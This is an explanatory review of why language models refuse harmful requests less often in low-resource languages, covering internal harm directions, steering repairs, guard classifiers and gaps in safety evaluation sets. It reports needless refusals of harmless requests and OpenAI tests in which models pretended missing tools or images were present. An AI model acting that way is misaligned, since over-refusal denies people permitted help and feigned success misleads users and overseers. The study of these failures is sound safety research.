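A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and failed to refuse. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the first failure requires more training in Yoruba, while the second may need only an adjustment so that the model refuses requests it detects as harmful.

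To find out which is happening, researchers examine the vectors a model computes as it reads a request. In this work, a model "recognises" harm if these vectors differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. A model can meet this definition without understanding why a request is harmful.

### The harm registers, but too weakly

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call it incomplete to explain these failures by saying that models don't recognize harmful requests. That used to be the common explanation. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) attributed weak safety outside English to vectors that barely separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

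One study tested three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in ten languages that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, and 78.9% in seven languages that each make up between 0.1% and 1%. In the six languages below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), they refused only 43.9% of the harmful requests, along with 9.9% of the harmless ones.

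The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemma still refused 70.3% of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages, while Qwen refused 28.8%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there did not depend on whether a request was harmful. Some of the non-refusals may also have been garbled, as most of Llama's were in Somali.

To look inside the models, Aziz and colleagues built a harmfulness score. They averaged a model's vectors for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the direction v that leads from the harmless average to the harmful one. The score of a request x is

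s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the model's vector at the last token of the request, in one of its middle layers, and v has length 1. A higher score means that the request looks more like the harmful ones.

The researchers then applied this score to languages they had not used to build it. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the score ranked the harmful one higher more than 85% of the time in most languages, including some where the model rarely refused. Chance would be 50%. The information needed to tell the two kinds of request apart was still present, but harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages.

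An invented example shows why such a shift matters. Suppose that harmful requests in English score 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the model refuses anything above 7. The cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so the model refuses about 93% of harmful requests. In Yoruba, the average drops to 7, and the model refuses only half. But if harmless requests average 2 with the same spread, a harmful request still outscores a harmless one 96% of the time, so the scores distinguish the two kinds well.

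A real model has no single cut-off, so Aziz and colleagues tested the idea by shifting the models' vectors in the harmful direction. This restored many refusals, which shows that the direction influences refusals rather than merely correlating with them. Lower-resource languages needed a larger shift, as we would expect from the example. Some harmful requests still got no refusal however large the shift, so low scores don't fully explain the failures.

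### How much do the models really recognise?

The weakest part of this evidence is the choice of harmless requests. They came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, while the harmful ones came from collections of requests about crimes and abuses. A score could separate the two by subject or a few alarming words, without reflecting what the user wants. A harder test would use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that on such harder comparisons, the models' representation of harm does get worse as a language's resources decrease.

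Models often refused close to half of the benign prompts in *TukaBench*, with no clear difference between English and African languages. The study suggests that safety mechanisms respond too much to unsafe-sounding words and too little to what the sentence means.

Recognition of harm also seems to fail outright in the languages with the least text. *Minionese* (2026) could read harmfulness from three models' vectors in all but the very lowest-resource languages. Most of the failures it classified were mixed, meaning that the model represented the harm but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In a few, all in the lowest-resource group, the model failed to detect the harm.

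Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. A measure of how cleanly harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters, on which zero means complete overlap, fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

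This low figure could mean that recognition failed, but it doesn't rule out a usable signal. It measures the overall distance between vectors, and two groups can differ reliably in one direction while overlapping in most others. Ivanova also found that the refusal signal in Bashkir and Tajik was strongest in layers other than the one that worked for English.

When Ivanova strengthened the English refusal signal inside the model, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model probably has both problems in those two languages. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so translation errors may also have made some Bashkir requests hard to understand.

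Poor comprehension is the more natural explanation for some results in Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that even Aya 101, which had been trained on Yoruba, understood the language poorly and never refused a Yoruba prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts well in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and rarely gave harmful answers in any of them.

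### Does LoDNA's analysis conflict with this?

Oppong and colleagues, who built the LoDNA prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, also looked inside Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They measured how much of the English refusal signal survives in each language:

retained signal = (r_en · r_L) ÷ (r_en · r_en) × 100%

Here r_en is the average difference between the vectors for harmful and safe prompts in English, and r_L is the same difference in language L. In the invented example, the gap between harmful and safe scores is 8 in English and 5 in Yoruba, so Yoruba retains 62.5% of the English signal.

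The real figures were far lower. Nearly every combination of model and language retained less than 10%, and some figures were slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

Oppong and colleagues also conclude that models represent harmful ideas in these languages without connecting them to refusal. Their main evidence is that literal and culturally adapted versions of the harmful prompts produced very similar results inside the models. But a model can produce similar results for both versions without representing either as harmful. The calculation also subtracts the same average for safe prompts from both, which makes them look more alike.

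The studies' measurements are harder to reconcile. If scores spread as in the invented example, a language that retained 10% of the signal would have a gap of 0.8, and a harmful request would outscore a harmless one 61% of the time. The studies share two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two languages (Amharic and Swahili). In three of the four combinations, the retained signal for literal translations was slightly negative, so harmful prompts scored no higher on average than safe ones. Yet Aziz and colleagues found the two kinds of request clearly separable in the same models and languages.

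Differences in method could explain this. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from unrelated collections, one for English and another for the African languages, so their figures partly reflect differences between those collections. They also took their main figures from layer 16 in all three models, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where the direction most influenced refusals (layer 10 in Llama).

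The MBZUAI study is therefore better evidence on whether the models recognise harm, and only it intervened in the models to test cause and effect. LoDNA has better prompts, because native speakers corrected and adapted them. Running the MBZUAI analysis on LoDNA's harmful prompts, with closely matched harmless ones, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

The evidence so far suggests that small open models recognise harmful requests in languages such as Swahili but fail to refuse them. In languages with less training data, failure to recognise the harm appears to become the main cause. Outside researchers can't run these tests on the largest commercial models, because the tests require access to a model's internal vectors.

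### Recalibrating the model

When harmful requests score too low, lowering the cut-off restores refusals but also blocks more harmless requests, because the gap between their scores has shrunk. In the invented example, moving the cut-off from 7 to 4 restores the 93% refusal rate in Yoruba but raises needless refusals from about 0.6% to 16%.

Aziz and colleagues reduced this problem by training a small classifier on ten directions instead of one and setting its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. The software strengthens the refusal signal inside the model when the classifier labels a request harmful, and makes a refusal less likely when it labels the request harmless. The model's weights don't change. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

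| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

Across the three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The improvement outweighs the added needless refusals overall, but the results were poor in some languages. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful requests after the repair, but also 48.6% of harmless ones.

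Two older methods of the same type did much worse with the same examples. CAST's refusal rate was 51.9% on harmful requests and 18.3% on harmless ones. AdaSteer's rates were 59.6% and 52.8%, so it barely distinguished between the two.

The 32 examples mattered most for Llama. With a threshold set only on high-resource languages, the repair helped Qwen and Gemma but lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 32.5% to 24.3%. The scores had evidently shifted differently in each model.

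The remaining failures also differed between Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, the classifier had nearly always missed the harm. In two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly labelled the request harmful, but the model still didn't refuse it after the push. In Amharic, such cases made up 52.1% of all harmful requests. A better threshold can't fix these cases, and a model with very weak Amharic may be unable to write a coherent refusal.

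GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and a human check of 600 found that it counted too many as refusals, so all these refusal rates are probably somewhat high. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes a similar repair for Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa and reports that it did not affect the model's replies to harmless Yoruba prompts.

### Why ordinary safety training helps less

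Recalibration works around a gap that Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, trace to safety training and the data behind it. Before safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful replies at similar rates in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource languages (80.4%). Safety training lowered the rate to 35.6% in high-resource languages, but only to 57.0% in low-resource ones.

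A likely reason refusals fail in low-resource languages is the reward model, which scores replies during training so that the main model learns to produce better ones. Developers test a reward model by having it pick the better of two replies, so guessing gives 50%. According to Lucas and colleagues, multilingual reward models were right 63% to 66% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% to 50% in low-resource ones.

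A reward model with 65% accuracy pushes the model the right way in 65 of every 100 comparisons and the wrong way in 35, which leaves a net push of 30. At 50%, the pushes cancel out, and more training doesn't help. Such a reward model can't teach a model to answer harmless requests either, so it could cause needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

The accuracy figures come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and Lucas and colleagues ask others to replicate them in more languages. Newer reward models may well be better. The figures don't contradict the MBZUAI study, because comparing two replies in Khmer takes more knowledge of Khmer than noticing that a request is about weapons.

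### Training on refusals in 12 languages

Developers can train a model directly on pairs of good and bad replies, without a reward model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) does this with RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. Each example contains a harmful request, a refusal and an unsafe answer. Training makes the refusal more likely and the unsafe answer less likely.

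They started from versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably, so that any improvement would come from the new training. The table shows the unsafe-response rate on 1,400 test requests per language. The "smaller languages" are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 70B, all 12 languages (%) | 70B, smaller languages (%) | 8B, all 12 languages (%) |
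|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0 | 67.93 | 68.69 | 59.38 |
| English only | 2,889 | 5.12 | 9.06 | 2.52 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.89 | 5.18 | 3.20 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 3.52 |

English-only training removed most of the unsafe answers in every language, so refusals learned in English do carry over. But the 70B model still had high rates of unsafe answers in some languages, such as 19.80% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian rate to 1.47%.

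The 12-language set also had 12 times as many examples as the English-only set, so part of its advantage may come from quantity. The choice of languages probably matters too. Expanding from English to six languages multiplied the data by six and cut the rate in the smaller languages by less than half. Adding those smaller languages only doubled the data, but cut the rate by 85%.

The 8B model gave the opposite result, with 2.52% after English-only training and 3.52% after training on all 12 languages. But English-only training also made the model much worse at replying in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Its lower score after English-only training may therefore come partly from switching to a language in which it had learned to refuse.

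The paper's main results don't include a refusal rate for harmless requests. This is a serious omission because every training example rewards a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse too much. Average scores on Global-MMLU fell by at most about 0.3 points, but a multiple-choice test of general knowledge is unlikely to reveal needless refusals. Krasnodębska and colleagues also call languages such as Polish low-resource, while the MBZUAI study puts Polish in its high-resource group. The results may not carry over to Yoruba or Khmer, where good training refusals are harder to produce.

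### Safety data in pre-training

Lucas and colleagues want developers to include safety examples in pre-training, so that a model learns what counts as abuse in a language as it learns the language itself. They say this reduces harm by 78% to 89%, but they take that figure from the Aya paper, whose title describes an "instruction finetuned" model. Fine-tuning comes after pre-training, so the figure is poor evidence for their proposal. They also give no rate of needless refusals.

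The idea is still reasonable, especially for languages in which recognition itself fails, because changing a threshold can't supply information the model never learned. It is also the most expensive of these repairs to test, because it requires pre-training a model again.

### Multilingual guard classifiers

A guard classifier can block a harmful request even if the main model doesn't recognise it, but the classifier must also work in the language of the request. Some guard models now reportedly cover many languages, 119 in the case of Qwen3Guard, though much of their training data is machine-translated from English.

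*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five open systems in 11 languages, including two multilingual guard models. The systems had to distinguish hateful sentences from harmless ones that share the same words, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used by the group it refers to. They did worse than a native speaker in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

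A guard's false alarms are the equivalent of needless refusals. In an earlier English test cited in the same study, four detectors wrongly flagged roughly 60% to 82% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs. Among the five newer systems, one produced both the most false alarms and the most missed harm in the same language, so speakers of that language were less protected from hate speech and had more of their harmless text flagged. These tests cover hate speech, and a guard may do better on plain requests for something illegal.

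Training guard classifiers on the languages in question helps, though the evidence for low-resource languages is thin. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained small classifiers on data in English and ten African languages, but they still did better in English. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 guard classifiers on 50 dialects of English, a milder version of the problem. Without extra training, accuracy averaged 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. Training on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the gap to 0.2 points or less, but the guards still missed harmful content about 6 points more often in six of the dialects.

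Later training removed nearly all of the difference. Lucas and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that such training can't make up for what pre-training left out, but the result seems to suggest the opposite. However, those guards had already been trained on a great deal of English, and a guard for Twi or Igala would start with much less text in its language.

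## What do evaluation sets leave out?

Researchers found most of the failures described so far with tests built to look for them. Developers and customers usually judge a model by more general evaluation sets, which can reveal a failure only if they contain the kind of input that causes it. Researchers use the term "coverage" for the extent to which a set includes the kinds of input a model will receive in use. Several audits have counted the languages that evaluation sets cover, but the audits contain much less information about long or damaged inputs. This makes it harder to check LatticeFlow AI's claim that benchmarks almost never include malformed input.

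### Languages

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, the newest from December 2024. English is the only language in 113 of them (78.5%), and Chinese is the only language in ten. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French each have one dataset in that language alone, and the other 16 datasets combine English with at least one other language. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English. The other 143 together cover 31 languages.

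Research papers show a similar imbalance. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety" in five years of papers from the ACL conferences and workshops, a leading group of venues for language technology. They read nearly 300 papers and discarded the 28% that were about something else. The table shows the remaining papers.

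| Year | English only | Other languages, with or without English | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the gap between research on English and on other languages is widening. It grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the share of papers on English alone shows no clear trend. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears in about a tenth as many papers as English. Afrikaans appears in one, which also covers about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers never name the language studied, so readers could easily assume the results hold for every language.

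General multilingual benchmarks cover many languages but rarely test safety. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 of them, containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. It counted each language in a dataset as a separate entry. Only about 25 entries test safety or toxicity, nearly all of them in higher-resource languages. The ten languages with the most resources typically have tests for 14 of the audit's 15 task types, while the 160 with the fewest usually have tests for one to three.

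The figure of 25 doesn't include every multilingual safety test, since the toxicity benchmark RTP-LX alone covers 28 languages. It does show how little safety testing there is in the benchmarks that developers use to call a model multilingual. The audit is inconsistent about how many languages appear in only one dataset. Uppadhyay and colleagues report 36%, but they also report 48 of 219, which is 22%. By either figure, dozens of languages have no second dataset to check the first one's results against.

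*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 27 safety benchmarks and 10 general-ability benchmarks. Low-resource languages are the main focus of nine of the 10 ability benchmarks but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to build tests in these languages, and have mostly built them to measure ability.

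The same review scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on its coverage of dialects and mixed-language text. Eighteen of the safety benchmarks scored 0 and only three scored 2. Two of those three come from Singapore, where people mix English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil within a sentence. These scores involve a lot of judgement. A second reviewer rescored 12 of the benchmarks and matched the original score only 51% of the time across all the criteria, and agreement on dialect coverage was among the weakest. But 92% of the scores were within one point of each other, so a different reviewer might count a different number of zeros but would probably still find poor coverage.

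Testing only with formal prompts can overstate a model's safety. Mustafa and Wu cite an Indonesian benchmark on which models that seemed safe with formal prompts gave unsafe replies much more often to prompts in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The benchmark also includes seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism, that two widely used lists of harms leave out.

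### Long and damaged messages

Most safety prompts are very short. AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions from 2023 that many later studies reuse, consists of single sentences of about a dozen words. Even a very large set can contain no long inputs. HolisticBias, which tests for social bias, has 459,800 test cases, but according to Röttger and colleagues, they were made by inserting about 600 descriptions into 26 sentence templates, such as "I am an [attribute1] who is [attribute2]." If each case takes ten tokens, the whole set comes to 4.6 million tokens, which would fit into five context windows of a million tokens.

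The table compares these two sets with the long-context safety tests described earlier. The token counts for the first three rows are estimates.

| Test | Input length in tokens | Share of a million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias | about 10 | 0.001% |
| AdvBench | about 15 | 0.0015% |
| LongSafety | 7,000 to 10,000 on average | about 1% |
| Inferred-harm test (Fu and colleagues) | up to 64,000 | 6.4% |
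| Padded AgentHarm (Hadeliya and colleagues) | up to 200,000, and 800,000 for one model | 20%, and 80% for one model |

Logs of real conversations show what people send to language models. WildChat contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar log from 2023 that covers 25 models. User messages average about 300 tokens in WildChat, roughly 20 times the length of an AdvBench prompt, and about 70 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M, roughly 5 times the length. More than three quarters of safety datasets are entirely in English, but only about half of WildChat's conversations are.

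Even so, an average message of 300 tokens is tiny compared with a modern context window. The main omission from short test prompts is the occasional very long input, such as a pasted contract or a conversation that has gone on for weeks. These inputs are probably more common today than in the logs, because the models of 2023 had much smaller windows and people weren't yet using them as agents that read files for hours.

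Errors are harder to compare because neither log labels typos or cut-off messages. The best evidence is indirect and comes from how researchers make safety prompts. About half of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed are hand-written, mostly by the researchers themselves, and very few contain natural conversations between users and models. Researchers tend to proofread what they publish, so their prompts probably contain fewer errors than the messages people type on their phones, often without checking them. This makes LatticeFlow AI's claim plausible for safety sets, but checking it properly would require counting the damaged prompts in each set.

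Developers can't replace safety sets with random samples of logs, because few real messages are requests that a model should refuse.

### Finding gaps with a model's own concepts

Auditors find only the kinds of gap they decide to count. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2026) uses a model's internal vectors to find gaps that nobody listed in advance.

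The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each of the language model's internal vectors as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of concepts. Software then labels each concept based on the texts that activate it. One label is "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams".

The method begins by running every test item through the model and measuring how strongly each concept is active. For concept c in item i, the score is the average over the item's tokens:

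s(c, i) = (1 ÷ number of tokens in i) × Σⱼ activation of c at token j

It then adds up these scores over all the items in benchmark b and divides the total by the average total for all concepts:

coverage(b, c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) ÷ average over all concepts c′ of Σᵢ s(c′, i)

Suppose a dictionary has only three concepts, and their totals in a benchmark are 9 for football, 3 for arithmetic and 0 for cooking. The average total is 4, and dividing each total by 4 gives coverage of 2.25, 0.75 and 0. The final step averages each concept's coverage over a collection of benchmarks, with equal weight for each benchmark. A concept whose average coverage is close to zero counts as missing.

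Bohacek and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and bias. They found 314 missing concepts, about 1% of the dictionary. One was "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which a model often should do when a message is damaged. LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, lacked "Mathematical and logical concepts across multiple languages".

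Some of the other gaps are less surprising. Concepts about refusing requests and keeping professional boundaries were among the least covered, but none of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. A different set of benchmarks would have filled at least some of these gaps.

The method seems to find real omissions. In SWE-Bench, a programming test built from twelve software projects, it identified compilers and computer security as poorly covered, and none of the twelve projects is about either. The coverage scores were also stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.025 when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the test items.

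The same scores can show where a model is weak. The method averages the model's results on a benchmark, giving more weight to items where a concept is more active. If a concept scores 3 in an item the model gets right and 1 in an item it gets wrong, the model's performance on that concept is 75%. A low figure can mean the model handles the concept badly or the concept happens to occur in hard questions.

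The method can only find concepts that the model already represents, so if a model has learned almost nothing about Igala, the analysis may not show that Igala is missing from a benchmark. The method also averages over tokens, which removes the effect of length. This is sensible for comparing topics, but it means the scores can't show that a benchmark lacks long inputs. Counting languages and tokens is still the better way to find those gaps.

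### What do developers' safety tests contain?

Developers also have private evaluation sets, which they describe in system cards. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI's standard set of requests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated". Recent models scored almost perfectly on it, so it could no longer show whether a new model was safer than the last. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing those results and instead report results on a harder set, the Production Benchmarks.

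OpenAI's Production Benchmarks consist of conversations that resemble real use of its products. Like the older evaluation set, they cover several languages, but they include many more multi-turn conversations. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

This is a clear improvement on single, carefully written requests. But a failure can enter such a set only after a person or program has noticed it. If OpenAI's graders are worse at spotting a harmful reply in Hausa than in English, Hausa failures will be under-represented. OpenAI reports results by type of harm, and its description of the set doesn't give the languages or conversation lengths, so outsiders can't tell how well it covers either.

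For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added a test that it calls deployment simulation. It took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. The sample excluded conversations with images and conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data. From the results, OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its policy on harassment.

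Because the conversations are real, they include typos, mixed languages and long histories in roughly the proportions that these users produce them, but this also means the sample contains few examples of rare inputs. Suppose that one turn in 10,000 is in Yoruba and that the violation rate there is ten times as high, at 86 per 100,000. OpenAI would need about 1,160 Yoruba turns to expect a single violation, and therefore a sample of nearly 12 million turns. Random sampling gives a good estimate for ordinary use, but learning much about Yoruba would also require a targeted test.

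OpenAI has also tested a kind of damaged input, although it classes the results as deception. In its GPT-5 tests, it disabled tools that a task required, or asked about images it had removed, and measured how often the model responded as if nothing were wrong. With missing images, the rate was 87% for the older o3 model and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%. These tests cover missing material well, but not typos, wrong encodings or gibberish.

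Anthropic's cards separate edge-case inputs from safety in a different way. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the long-context and multilingual tests in its capabilities chapter. Anthropic also listed long-context and multilingual tests under capabilities for Claude Opus 5. The September card's chapter on harmful requests is organised by type of harm and by whether a test has one turn or several. Some of those requests may well be long or in languages other than English, but the card's summary gives no separate safety results for them. It does report that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs".

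Such omissions used to be common across the industry. In 2025, Yong and colleagues reviewed the published reports on 24 leading models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described both multilingual safety training and attempts to break the model's safeguards in several languages.

### Why do evaluation sets look like this?

The easiest ways to make a safety dataset are to write the prompts yourself, have a model write them, or take them from an older dataset. All three tend to produce short, clean text. About a fifth of the datasets published since 2023 in the review by Röttger and colleagues consist entirely of text written by language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets took some or all of their prompts from older ones, and in 2024, 34 of 59 did. Reusing prompts saves work and makes results easier to compare,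 but the new datasets also inherit the gaps in the older ones.

Filters then remove much of the unusual text that remains. To build RefusEU, the set of refusals in 12 European languages, Krasnodębska and colleagues had models generate more than 100,000 prompts per language. They dropped prompts that a language-identification program didn't assign to the expected language, and kept only those that two guard classifiers both labelled unsafe, which left just over 4,000 examples per language. A prompt that switches between Slovak and English may fail the first filter, and a harmful prompt with so many typos that a guard classifier misses it will fail the second. Both filters are reasonable ways to remove errors, and many of the discarded prompts must have been useless, but a test set built this way contains mostly requests that guard classifiers already detect.

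Filters that reject unpredictable text can be even harsher. Mustafa and Wu cite a study in which such filters, used as a defence against attacks, blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones. A researcher who used the same kind of filter to clean a dataset would lose most of its Bengali and mixed-language text.

Translation is the cheapest way to add languages to an evaluation set. Nine tenths of MultiJail's prompts were translated from English. In the general benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited, 56% of the entries were translated from English, 36% were originally written in the language being tested, and 8% were partly adapted.

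Safety prompts are particularly hard to translate. According to Mustafa and Wu, one Chinese and English benchmark was translated with a different service after ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe text and sometimes changed it. LinguaSafe, another benchmark, reduced the error rate of its Bengali translations from 71% to 12% by having a language model adapt the text and people correct it. Translation can therefore be much better than its reputation suggests, but translated prompts still start from what English speakers thought to ask.

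Native speakers can write prompts that translation would never produce, but they are harder to find and cost more. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions and outside funding. RTP-LX paid professional translators $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts to each culture. If a translator adapted 20 prompts an hour, 1,000 prompts in each of 28 languages would take 1,400 hours and cost roughly $27,000 to $76,000. Hiring native speakers also doesn't guarantee a balanced set. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

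Long tests are expensive for a different reason, which is the amount of input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, sending 1,000 prompts of about a million tokens each would cost $8,000, plus $20 for replies averaging 500 tokens. If the prompts were 20 tokens each and the replies still averaged 500, the whole test would cost about $20, including 16 cents for input.

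A company that trains frontier models can easily afford $8,000, and it pays less than the list price to run its own model. But a useful test needs more than one run. Adding 1,000 harmless prompts of the same length, to check for needless refusals, doubles the cost to about $16,000. Testing both sets in ten languages raises it to $160,000, and running every prompt five times, to separate real differences from random ones, raises it to $800,000. Most university groups can't afford that, and Hadeliya and colleagues had already left the Claude models out of their long-context study because of budget limits.

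Checking the prompts could cost even more. A million tokens, or roughly 555,000 English words, would take about 37 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all 1,000 prompts would take 37,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Testers therefore tend to fill long prompts with random words, public-domain books or generated text. They don't need to read this filler closely, but real users rarely send anything like it.

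## How can a good score hide these failures?

An evaluation can overstate a model's performance even when its test set includes unusual inputs. This can happen for statistical reasons, because test items are badly translated, or because judges accept bad replies.

### Rare inputs in a random sample

Suppose 0.1% of the messages a model receives are in Yoruba, and a developer tests it on 500 messages picked at random. The chance that none of them is in Yoruba is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The developer would need about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one in Yoruba. If the test of 500 included one Yoruba message and the model failed on it, the score would fall by only 0.2 points.

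A perfect score also leaves room for failures. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model has no failures in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence. Under this "rule of three", 500 trials without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, and a developer would need about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. This matters most for test sets on which new models already score almost perfectly, such as OpenAI's older safety set.

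The usual margin of error is misleading for a perfect score. The standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s) ÷ n), which is zero when s is 100%, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on intervals calculated this way for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* uses a better method. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 50 English prompts of one type and 25 of another, but the 95% intervals for its rate of unsafe answers run up to 7.1% and 13.3%.

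### What an average conceals

Suppose that a test has 2,000 harmful prompts, 20 of them in low-resource languages. The model refuses 44% of those 20, about the rate that Aziz and colleagues found in their six low-resource languages, and 98% of the rest. Its overall refusal rate is

(1,980 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.44) ÷ 2,000 = 97.5%

Now suppose a new version refuses 98.5% of the other prompts but none of the 20. Its overall rate is also 97.5%, so the developer would see no change, although the model no longer refuses anything in those languages.

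A separate score for the 20 prompts would reveal the problem but measure it imprecisely. If the model refused nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate would run from about 26% to 66%. How researchers combine results can also change which model looks safest, as it did in Migone's study of 79 languages.

### Many items, little information

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many test items are variants of one another. For example, GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. A model that solves one variant can usually solve the next, so the second adds little information.

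*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 of these problems and checking how much a small Qwen model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates.

Survey researchers estimate the loss of information with a formula called the design effect:

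design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74, so with ten problems per template the design effect is 7.7, and the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. Adding variants barely helps, since even 1,000 problems from each of the ten templates would be worth fewer than 14 independent ones.

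Measured variation increased even more than the formula predicts, mainly because the draws from 100 templates used up much of a small pool, which made their scores unusually stable. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals don't account for the overlap between problems, and with ten templates they contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

HolisticBias, the social-bias test with 459,800 cases, has only 26 templates. If results within a template had a correlation of 0.01, the full set would provide about as much information as 2,600 independent cases, even without counting the overlap between cases that share a description.

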